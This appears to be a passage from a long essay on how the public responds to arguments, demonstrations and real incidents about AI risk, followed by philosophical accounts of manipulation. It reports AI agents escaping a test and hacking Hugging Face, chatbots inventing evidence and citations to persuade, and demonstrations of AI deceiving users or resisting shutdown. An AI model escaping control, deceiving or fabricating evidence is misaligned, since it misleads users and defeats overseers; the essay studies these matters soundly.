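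### Are able reasoners any easier to convince?

In a 2017 study of what they called motivated numeracy, Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave a reason to doubt Nesov's assumption that argument at least works on people who are good at reasoning. They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream helped. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

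About 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. Many people say the cream works because they see that 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers got this right more often, as we'd expect.

Other participants saw the same numbers, now labelled as showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that hadn't. This time, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan's explanation is that people accept the quick answer if they like it. If they don't, those who can do the sum do it and find the answer they prefer. People who can't do the sum don't have that option, so the political gap was widest among the most numerate.

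If this were generally true, skilled reasoners could be the hardest people to persuade on any subject where they had taken a side. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm that the gap grows with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public.

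Even the original pattern has a more innocent explanation. If you have good reason to think a policy reduces crime, a table that seems to show the opposite is surprising, so it makes sense to check the arithmetic more carefully. Political loyalty and prior knowledge usually favor the same conclusion, so their effects are hard to separate.

So there is little evidence that able people are especially closed to argument, and not much more that they are the only ones open to it. In any case, American political parties had not taken sides on AI risk in 2009, so few listeners would have had a party position to defend.

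### How hard are people to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are generally hard to fool, whatever their education. His evolutionary argument is that if our ancestors had believed whatever they were told, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and human communication would have broken down. He thinks it survived because people check what they hear against what they already believe and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. A good argument may still persuade them to accept a claim that fails these checks.

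On this view, the 2009 participants had things nearly backwards. Someone who shrugs at the claim that machines might one day kill everybody is reacting as people normally do to a strange claim from a stranger. Argument is one of the few things that can overcome this caution. Mercier thinks we make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information, and he points to the many propaganda and advertising campaigns that changed few minds.

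Mercier argues that people who believe absurd things often don't act on those beliefs. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the centre of a child abuse ring. Many people said they believed it, but hardly any acted as though children nearby were in danger. A rare exception was the man who turned up at the restaurant with a rifle.

The experiments with lying chatbots are the best reply to Mercier. The participants compared the AI's claims with what they knew and weighed its arguments, much as he says people do, and this led them towards conclusions that were mostly false. Such checks protect a listener when a claim conflicts with something she knows, or when she can tell that the speaker is unreliable. They protect her much less against a fluent stranger who invents evidence about a subject she has never studied. During most of human evolution, no one could produce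 dozens of relevant claims in a few minutes on whatever subject a listener named.

Mercier could answer that moving a slider in a paid survey commits people to little, and one result from Costello and colleagues supports him. When they asked people to write a mock social media post, arguments against the conspiracy theories had improved the posts a great deal, while arguments in favour had made little difference. Arguments against were also more likely to shift belief by 40 points or more. In the first experiment they did so for 16 per cent of people, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. The lies seem to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth in it, but not that they should share it with friends.

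AI can also persuade people to do things that cost them money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it raised over three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But those donors weren't fooled, since the charity is real. It would be more worrying if people acted on a false claim because they couldn't check it. Almost nobody in the audience could check a warning about what an unreleased AI system did inside a laboratory.

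## What has happened when the public was shown AI risk?

In 2009 Roko and derekz could only guess how the public would respond to a warning about AI. Since then, researchers and campaigners have shown people arguments, headlines and stories, or had them argue with a chatbot, and asked how dangerous they think AI is. Most of these studies are small, and people who want the public to worry ran several of them. A real incident also occurred in July 2026, when AI agents escaped a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

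### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal 2024 project by AI Impacts, had about 570 Americans estimate how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless. Each person then read one short argument and gave a second estimate. The largest of the four rounds had 500 participants.

In the first round, which listed counterarguments under every argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it, and 12 kept it the same. Those who lowered it often still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts left the counterarguments out, estimates rose slightly overall. In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

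People who changed their estimate after reading a counterargument may have been weighing reasons, which Nesov doubted most people would do. A campaigner might instead take the change as a reason to keep quiet about objections.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people weighed the arguments carefully. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, as it should have, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. That may be right, but only about 45 people would have read each argument in the largest round, so the rankings could be mostly noise. People who answered with a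 slider also changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the survey suggested that the figure in the argument was too low to raise most people's estimates. It gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance experts put on extinction, but the typical participant had started at 11 per cent, and the average was 24. Someone who has just said 24 per cent has good reason to lower their estimate on hearing that experts say 5.

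### Asking people whether they have changed

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a much more encouraging result. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned.

Wilson used different texts from AI Impacts and asked a different question. AI Impacts asked people for a number twice and calculated the difference. Wilson asked people once, afterwards, whether the reading had affected their concern. He offered three answers for "more", one for "less" and one for "no change", so anyone who wanted to be agreeable could tell which way to answer. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. No comparison group read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading one.

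Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction came last of six themes. People aged 18 to 24 ranked the extinction messages slightly higher, in fourth place.

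Trippenbach and his co-authors, who are campaigners, conclude that campaigns should talk about jobs and children. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The test didn't measure any of these causes. It also didn't measure persuasion, because respondents had to choose a best message even if none of the four had any effect on them.

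The best evidence on how warnings affect beliefs comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three experiments randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either to a control group that read no headlines or to read five news headlines, with their opening text, on one of three topics: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. In the two experiments that measured it, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The same question on a ten-point scale showed a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

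Headlines have a modest effect. They didn't consistently make people worry less about present harms, which critics of such warnings had feared they would. Everyone, including those who had just read about catastrophe, still thought the present harms more likely. The main results don't separate people by education or knowledge.

### An evening at Harvard

One study does separate people by how much they already knew. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who put objections to him, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how 89 members of the audience judged the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment beforehand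 and afterwards:

| Had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less about AI risk changed their estimates more. Estimates before the event were similar regardless of familiarity, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. The event consisted of argument, with objections and replies. If argument reached only people who already knew the subject, the table would show larger changes among those who had heard more.

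There are several reasons for caution. Nobody surveyed a similar audience at a different talk, so some of the change could come from people wanting to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world, and its typical estimate was already about 50 per cent before the talk. (AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023.) The "experts" were self-described, and the 20 per cent who lowered their estimates were two people. People who attend book talks at Harvard may know little about AI, but they probably reason well, so the study offers some evidence about the role of knowledge but none about people who would find the argument hard to follow.

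The newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is also a little worrying because they had spent only an hour, mostly with one side's best advocate. Kestin and Soares take this gain as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs.

Kestin's objections did not produce the fall that AI Impacts saw when it listed counterarguments. One difference is that Soares was there to answer them. A reader of AI Impacts had suggested a similar fix, adding a reply after each counterargument.

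### A chatbot for sceptics

A speaker can't answer every listener's private objection. In conversation, Mikhail Samin, who campaigns about AI risk, made a habit of listening for what each person was missing and telling them that, whether they drove for Uber or worked for a member of parliament. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) presents a chatbot built to do the same. It asks for the user's age, profession and reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone, then argues against those reasons. The method is close to the one Costello and colleagues used on conspiracy theories.

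The evidence that the chatbot works is much weaker than theirs. After a reply, users can rate how helpful it was on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin announced the chatbot, 24 people had left ratings, with an average of 4.46 and a median of 5, apparently out of 10. The two ends of the scale answer different questions, so it isn't clear what a 5 means. One person who was already convinced gave a zero. Samin said he was mostly worried, with good reason, that people who leave a rating may be unlike those who don't.

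In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, reported its own figures. It had asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, before and after they read an op-ed or watched a video, and it counted them as converted if AI joined the list or moved up it. Typically, between 30 and 65 per cent converted. Calling this conversion is generous, because people who have just read or watched something about AI causing extinction may list AI simply because it is on their minds.

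The chatbot was also criticised for making up facts. When a user on another forum asked it about expert opinion, it cited a figure of 69 per cent and quoted a passage from a survey. The user found neither in the survey, and every link the chatbot had supplied was dead. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". Replying in the comments on *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin said that the chatbot does invent links, as a notice on the page warns, but that nobody had programmed it to invent facts that helped its case. He pointed out that in the same conversation it had written that surveys do not show an overwhelming majority of researchers expecting disaster. He added that nearly all its conversations are about the arguments themselves, which it handles well.

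"Lying" seems to be the wrong word on the standard definition, but a reader who trusted the 69 per cent would have been as badly misinformed as by a lie. Samin's point about arguments helps less than it might, because a convincing argument can rest on false premises, as the lying chatbots' arguments did. This user checked, though he seems to have been a sceptic rather than someone the chatbot had frightened.

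Another user asked whether the same chatbot could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin replied that it depends on being right, but also that he was keeping the instructions private in case someone altered them to argue for anything. AI argued well for conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, which makes his concern about altered instructions easier to believe than his claim that the chatbot depends on being right. Someone suggested testing whether a similar chatbot does as well at persuading people that AI is no great risk.

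### Why an expert may shrug at a demonstration

All of this used words, whereas the 2009 proposal was to show people something. AI researchers can now do that without a stage robot, by publishing a test in which an AI system deceives its user or resists being switched off. In December 2024, members of LessWrong discussed why such demonstrations so often fail to impress people who know the field.

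After a demonstration, a knowledgeable optimist can look at the system's instructions and training data, say that any competent programmer would have expected the result, and see no reason to change his mind. He can say this about any demonstration, because every algorithm does what its code and data lead it to do. He may be fooling himself, since many things look obvious afterwards, and asking him to write down a prediction first would help to settle that. But he may also be right about the algorithm and wrong about something else, such as whether a company would be foolish enough to release a dangerous system. If he trusts that none would, it is hard to think of a demonstration, short of an actual disaster, that would refute that belief.

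One reply was a story about a traveller who goes back in time and explains chemistry and rifle design to someone who has never seen a gun. The listener follows every step but still laughs at the idea that a small lump of metal could hurt anybody from across a field. Then the traveller shoots an apple off the listener's outstretched hand. On this view, the demonstrations that have failed did so because they were weak.

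The story is persuasive about guns because the listener doubted what the gun could do, and the apple settles that doubt. Sceptics about AI doubt different things. Someone who thinks very capable AI is centuries away can be moved by a demonstration of capability, and the release of ChatGPT seems to have moved quite a few such people. Someone who expects capable AI but thinks it will be benevolent would need to see a capable system pursue a bad goal that nobody gave it. Someone who thinks humans could always regain control can't safely be shown otherwise. derekz's robot would have persuaded few of these sceptics, because hardly anyone doubts that a machine can drive a nail, and a staged crucifixion is no evidence of what a machine would choose to do.

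A little arithmetic shows why the same demonstration can reasonably move one person and not another. Take a woman who knows almost nothing about AI and puts the chance that it is dangerous at 10 per cent. She thinks that a dangerous kind of AI would probably be able to deceive its user (80 per cent), and that a harmless kind probably wouldn't (20 per cent). Then she watches it happen:

chance of danger = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

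Her estimate has tripled, and she hasn't made a mistake. A programmer who also started at 10 per cent should stay there if they were certain that the system would deceive its user in this test whether or not AI is dangerous.

So a demonstration may have more effect on people who know less because it tells them something new. Roko's explanation was instead that the people most moved aren't clever. If the demonstration does work by telling people something new, it is a kind of evidence, and responding to it is a kind of reasoning, like the Harvard newcomers' response to an argument. She still might not end up nearer the truth. If the programmer is right that a harmless system would have done the same thing, she has learned a fact about AI but concluded too much from it, and her concern would fall again if he explained this to her.

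No published experiment seems to have compared a demonstration of AI risk with an argument for it, so we don't know which would move the public more, or which would move less educated people more. The closest study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), surveyed 111 people who work or study in AI and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts: an argued passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. No text clearly changed participants' views more than the others. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed any difference that wasn't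 very large. It also used only written texts, so it didn't test a demonstration.

One of Wilson's four texts was a story about people gradually losing control of AI. It scored higher than the three more direct explanations (1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, against 1.24 to 1.52), but the difference could be due to chance. In a study that wasn't about AI risk, *The As-If Machine* (2026) found that a personalised simulation shifted attitudes to policy more than a written vignette did, possibly most on subjects where people's views were less settled.

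### Experts or everyone else?

If experts explain demonstrations away, campaigners might do better to address the general public instead, as one LessWrong member argued in 2025. He thought that nearly all researchers, politicians and people who spend their lives online had made up their minds, and that only a catastrophe would shift the rest. He also thought that the general public had hardly heard the arguments about AI risk, and that politicians would have to respond if enough people took them seriously. Nesov's view suggests the opposite approach, which is to direct arguments at the few people able to use them.

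The Harvard figures support him a little, since newcomers changed their views and self-described experts didn't. Field's results are mixed. His experts barely changed their views either, but we can't easily conclude that they had heard the case and rejected it, because 63 per cent had never encountered or had only heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risk. Learning about it may have made them worry, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

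Others on the forum disputed his account of experts. One said that researchers change their minds on these questions all the time, and that if papers and demonstrations have failed to convince them so far, that evidence may be at fault. By September 2026 major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the field had settled their views for good.

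A volunteer who hands out leaflets said that almost everyone campaigners meet already dislikes AI. Between a quarter and a half are open to the idea that it could kill everybody. Most of the others don't object to the idea, but they pay more attention to unemployment, weapons or faked videos. This is one person's impression, though it agrees with what Trippenbach and colleagues found. It also suggests that the difficulty is less that people reject the argument than that they have more immediate worries.

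### After the attack on Hugging Face

People can't dismiss a real event as theatre, and they can hear about it without choosing to attend a talk. Trippenbach and colleagues give an example from search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite open letters by famous scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The upsetting news led some people to look something up, though searching isn't the same as changing one's mind.

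The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to what the 2009 participants had in mind, because AI agents did harm that nobody had asked them to do. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports how Americans viewed AI after the attack. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March.

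Both of those readings came after the attack, so they don't show whether it had an effect. For earlier months, we know only that the figure was no higher than 39 per cent. The rise since August is also small. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and two polls of that size can easily differ by three points by chance.

Even a clear rise would have several possible causes. In September a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69 per cent of the poll's respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People were also arguing about data centres near their homes, and elections were coming in November. No pollster could schedule surveys for just before and just after the attack, as Crossen and colleagues did with the broadcast of *The Day After*.

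Polls taken after the attack show a worried public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and that they want to slow its development but not stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. People may have rated hacking so highly because they had just heard about a case of it, which would fit the availability explanation of vivid events. But they might have said the same in June, and we can't tell without an earlier poll.

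Poll results also depend heavily on wording. In the October poll, 57 per cent of Americans said AI is bad for society, against 39 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier. Opinion probably didn't shift by 18 points in that time. Nearly everyone in the October poll chose between good and bad, whereas half of those in the September poll said they weren't sure or gave no answer. Many Americans evidently lean against AI when pressed but otherwise say they don't know.

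People with views that loose may still be open to either side, and the issue is not yet fully partisan. Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right have both called for federal action, and CBS News found that opinions didn't closely follow party. But Donald Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and in October 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. If that gap widens, campaigners will face the kind of organised opposition that, in Zaller's model, makes well-informed people hard to persuade.

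## What makes an influence manipulative?

A campaigner could know how far fear, charm and argument each move people without knowing which are fair to use. Roko's phrase "not-quite rational persuasion" doesn't help much, because it rules out only direct lies and so also covers a child nagging for sweets. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is faulty in some way, but they have at least five accounts of what the fault is.

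Three cases will help to compare them:

1. Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money, but what he tells her, all weekend, is that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels.
2. A smoker who already knows that smoking causes cancer sees a genuine photograph of a diseased lung on the packet. It frightens him, and he gives up.
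3. Irving wants to borrow Tonya's car. He pays her compliments all evening until she wants to please him, and then he asks. She lends it to him.

The first case comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. It looks like manipulation, the photograph doesn't, and the charm could be judged either way. We should accept an account that contradicts our judgment about Janice or the smoker only if we have a good reason to change our minds.

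### Getting past a person's reason

Perhaps a manipulator gets past the listener's reason instead of appealing to it. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it. If a cinema could flash "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then went out and bought Coke, the message would have changed what they did without giving them anything to think about. (It almost certainly doesn't work that well.)

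But if bypassing reason means skipping it completely, hardly anything people do to each other qualifies. Janice thinks about her trip and her parents before she cancels. A teenager who starts smoking so his friends won't laugh at him may have reasoned accurately about what they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this strict reading, none of the ten everyday tactics it lists would be manipulation, not even making someone doubt her own judgment.

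Suppose instead that bypassing reason means using any influence that isn't itself a reason. Guilt trips now count, but so does far too much else. The photograph counts, because it gives the smoker no new information. So does asking a child who has hit her brother how she would feel if he hit her. Even a doctor's advice might count if the patient takes her word for it, as might a long queue outside a restaurant if the owner hopes passers-by will take it as a sign of good food. The patient and the passers-by don't examine the evidence, but trusting doctors and following queues are often sensible.

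Emotions are plausibly sometimes rational, since someone who feels no fear at the edge of a cliff is failing to respond to a real danger. If so, only some appeals to emotion bypass reason. But we still need to know which appeals are manipulative, and that is nearly the question we started with.

In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, the manipulator interferes with the listener's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The manipulator uses her ability to act for reasons to make her respond to them badly. This describes Janice's case well. We still have to decide whether the reasons that matter are the ones she believes she has, the ones that would serve her interests, or the moral ones.

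### Leading someone astray

Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, and much of the later debate is about his version of the idea. He compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. On this view, lying is one kind of manipulation because it aims to create a false belief, and a guilt trip is another because it aims to make the listener feel guilt she has no cause to feel.

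On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which it pushes someone, not on whether it is an argument. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counseling" and doesn't think it is manipulation. Barnhill makes a similar point with a second story about Janice, who this time has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should give the money back, and she does so out of guilt. He appeals to the same emotion for just as long as in the first story, but here she has a reason to feel guilty.

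The ideal setting has to be judged by someone's standards, and reasonable people disagree about it. One may think that an insult calls for anger, and another that it calls for mild annoyance. Noggle doubted that there is an objective answer for every emotion. He also rejected the listener's own standards, because a speaker who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore used the speaker's standards. On his account, a speaker acts manipulatively if he tries to move the listener away from what he himself thinks she should believe, want or feel.

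This makes manipulation resemble lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. Noggle accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but covers too much. In one of her invented examples, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush invades Iraq for that reason. Rove knows that this is far too selfish a reason to start a war, so he has moved Bush away from what Rove himself considers ideal. Yet he seems only to have given Bush information and advice.

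Barnhill considers adding that manipulation must make the listener act against his best interests. But a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine has manipulated him, even though this may save his life. Barnhill instead requires that the manipulator make the listener fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against the listener's interests, or is likely to be against them on this occasion. Excessive guilt is typically against a person's interests, but excessive concern for one's own career typically isn't.

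She also excludes lying and intimidation, and admits that these exceptions are tacked on. In her 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she doesn't specify whose ideals count. She suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on that point.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that the speaker's own standards are the wrong test of whether he is manipulating someone. He describes a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group, hoping to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes that a fearful, obedient student is an ideal one, so on Noggle's account he doesn't manipulate her. A more extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are serving him. On the same account, he can deceive people and play on their emotions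 without manipulating them. The more self-centred someone's idea of what is good for others, the harder it is for him to count as a manipulator, which seems backwards.

The account also counts some influences as manipulative when they are not. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, once treats the student with respect and explains something to her properly, although he still believes she would be better off uneducated. He has moved her away from what he considers her ideal state, but it would be absurd to call this manipulation.

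Werner also thinks that Noggle gives too little help to people who want to avoid manipulating anyone. Such a person has to ask what would be ideal for the listener, and it is unclear whether she should imagine herself in the listener's place with her own values or with the listener's. Her own values may have little to do with what is good for the listener, but if she adopts the listener's, she is no longer using her own standards.

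Objective standards would deal with the case of the principal but create another problem. Someone could count as manipulating a friend by encouraging an attitude that both had considered carefully and sincerely thought ideal, if they turned out to be wrong. Werner finds mixed accounts such as Barnhill's more promising, although they are more complicated. The dispute matters most for people with distorted values. It matters less for a campaigner who exaggerates a danger he knows is small, because he fails by his own standards as well as everyone else's.

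### Pressure that stops short of force

Some manipulators don't trick anybody. If a boy's friends tell him they will drop him unless he smokes, he learns something true that gives him a reason to smoke, and it is hard to say which of his beliefs or feelings is faulty. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that this kind of pressure works because the listener responds to reasons.

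Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early book on medical consent, saw manipulation of this kind as pressure that falls short of coercion. They described a patient whose doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced he should take it. He could refuse, but it would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. Rational persuasion would have put no pressure on him, while coercion would have put so much on him that nobody could reasonably expect him to resist.

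Some manipulation involves no pressure. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and he doesn't need to threaten or nag. Not all pressure is manipulative, either. A worker who says she will leave unless she gets a pay rise is only bargaining. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

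Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle's recent answer is that both produce mistakes. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure makes her act against her better judgment, as a dieter might when her host keeps offering her cake. This seems right about the dieter but is less convincing about the boy, who may have decided that keeping his friends is worth smoking a cigarette.

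### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Iago is a good example, and so is a surgeon who chooses his words carefully. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. The two statements give the same odds, and a patient who hears only one is unlikely to notice that the wording has swayed her.

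Defenders of this kind of influence reply that the surgeon has to choose some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the situation of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers but still shouldn't deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The surgeon may be unable to avoid influencing the patient, but that doesn't excuse choosing words for that purpose.

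The open guilt trip is the hardest case for this account. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and resent it, but still feel guilty enough to cancel. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds nagging and peer pressure, which usually work openly. He also mentions the tendency to follow the crowd, which isn't especially secret either and which the cult leader Jim Jones exploited.

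One possible reply is that an open guilt trip is a mild form of coercion. But Janice is free to go to Brazil, and her father hasn't threatened her. Others suggest that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That would cover someone who pretends to give impartial advice, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has no hidden intention.

Jongepier and Klenk also observe that people complain about manipulative advertisements while looking at them. If manipulation had to be hidden, those complaints would be mistaken. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that secrecy often makes manipulation more effective, whether or not it is part of the definition.

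Hidden influence can also be harmless. A nurse who speaks slowly to a frightened patient may calm him without his ever noticing why.

### Not caring whether there is a reason

According to Michael Klenk, manipulators are negligent in how they choose a method. They want one that works, and they don't care whether it shows the listener any reason to do what they want. Mike fits this description if he talked about danger only because he thought it would work better than talking about money. The boy's friends also fit it if they would have used flattery had they expected it to work better than threats.

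The account also separates manipulation from coercion. A robber does care about reasons, because his plan depends on your seeing that the gun gives you a good reason to hand over your wallet.

Klenk can also explain a case that the bypassing and trickery accounts struggle to explain. Moti Gorin imagines a politician who learns that her voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her, but she doesn't care about the environment. The voters have reasoned well and reached a true conclusion, so she hasn't bypassed their reason or misled them about the environment. Gorin still thinks she has manipulated them. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and she cared about her arguments only as a way to win, so she would presumably have used bad ones if they had won more votes.

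It isn't obvious that this is manipulation, though. A defence lawyer who believes her client is guilty may choose her arguments purely because they will convince the jury, yet we don't normally call a sound closing speech manipulative. One difference is that the jury knows she is paid to argue for one side, whereas the voters probably assume the politician means what she says. If that difference is what bothers us, the fault in Gorin's case is the politician's hidden motive, not her indifference to reasons.

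Jongepier and Klenk ask whether the account applies where people have no duty to take care over how they influence each other. They also worry that it strays too far from what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

On Klenk's account, there is nothing careless about testing which messages people find most compelling, as in the test where messages about jobs and children beat those about human extinction. But campaigners would be careless to publish the highest-scoring message without asking whether it was true and gave people a reason to act.

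### The same cases on each account

The table below shows how the accounts classify Janice's guilt trip, the smoker's photograph and Irving's charm. The bypassing account has two rows because its strict and loose readings give opposite results.

| Is it manipulation if manipulation is ... | Guilt trip | Frightening photograph | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping reason completely? | No | No | No |
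| Any influence that isn't a reason? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery, by the speaker's standards? | Yes, if Mike thinks Janice has no cause for guilt | No, if the publisher thinks the fear fits the danger | Only if Irving thinks Tonya's wish to please him is misplaced |
| Pressure short of coercion? | Yes | No, because the publisher adds no penalty for smoking | No, unless he has made it awkward to refuse |
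| Hidden influence? | No, if she can see what he is doing | No | Only if she can't easily tell why he is being so nice |
| Not caring about reasons? | Yes, if he chose guilt only because it works | No, if the publisher chose the picture to show what smoking does | Yes, if he chose charm only because it works |

The bypassing-reason account does worst, because on either reading it classifies the guilt trip and the photograph the same way. The hidden-influence account classifies the photograph correctly, but it doesn't count the guilt trip as manipulative when Janice sees through it. The other three accounts can classify both cases as we would expect, though for different reasons and only if we fill in some details. On the trickery account, for example, the photograph would be manipulative if its publisher expected it to make smokers overestimate the danger.

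Irving's charm is harder to judge because so much depends on what he is thinking. Barnhill says that flirting when you ask someone for a date needn't be manipulative, though she thinks the nurse's flirting is. This is plausibly because enjoying someone's company is a reason to go out with them, but not to take heart medicine. It may be some reason to lend them your car, which is perhaps why Irving's case seems less clear than the nurse's.

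Perhaps no single definition will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the standard examples, for instance by exploiting a weakness or by treating a person like a machine to be operated. He doesn't think there is a sharp boundary. In later work, Barnhill suggests getting around the problem by finding the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This is good advice for cases like that of Janice, whose father makes her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong. We can object to that without settling whether he also bypassed her reason.

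### Testing machines for manipulation

Researchers who study AI need a definition they can apply now. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion by AI, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and rules of thumb or misrepresents information. The definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is similar but includes the word "deliberately". Both definitions combine the ideas of bypassing reason and trickery.

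On these definitions, the chatbot that invented evidence for conspiracy theories was manipulative. That seems right, even though it offered arguments and people followed them. It is less clear whether open pressure is manipulative. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it will be hurt if she logs off may be exploiting a bias, or it may just be making it unpleasant for her to leave.

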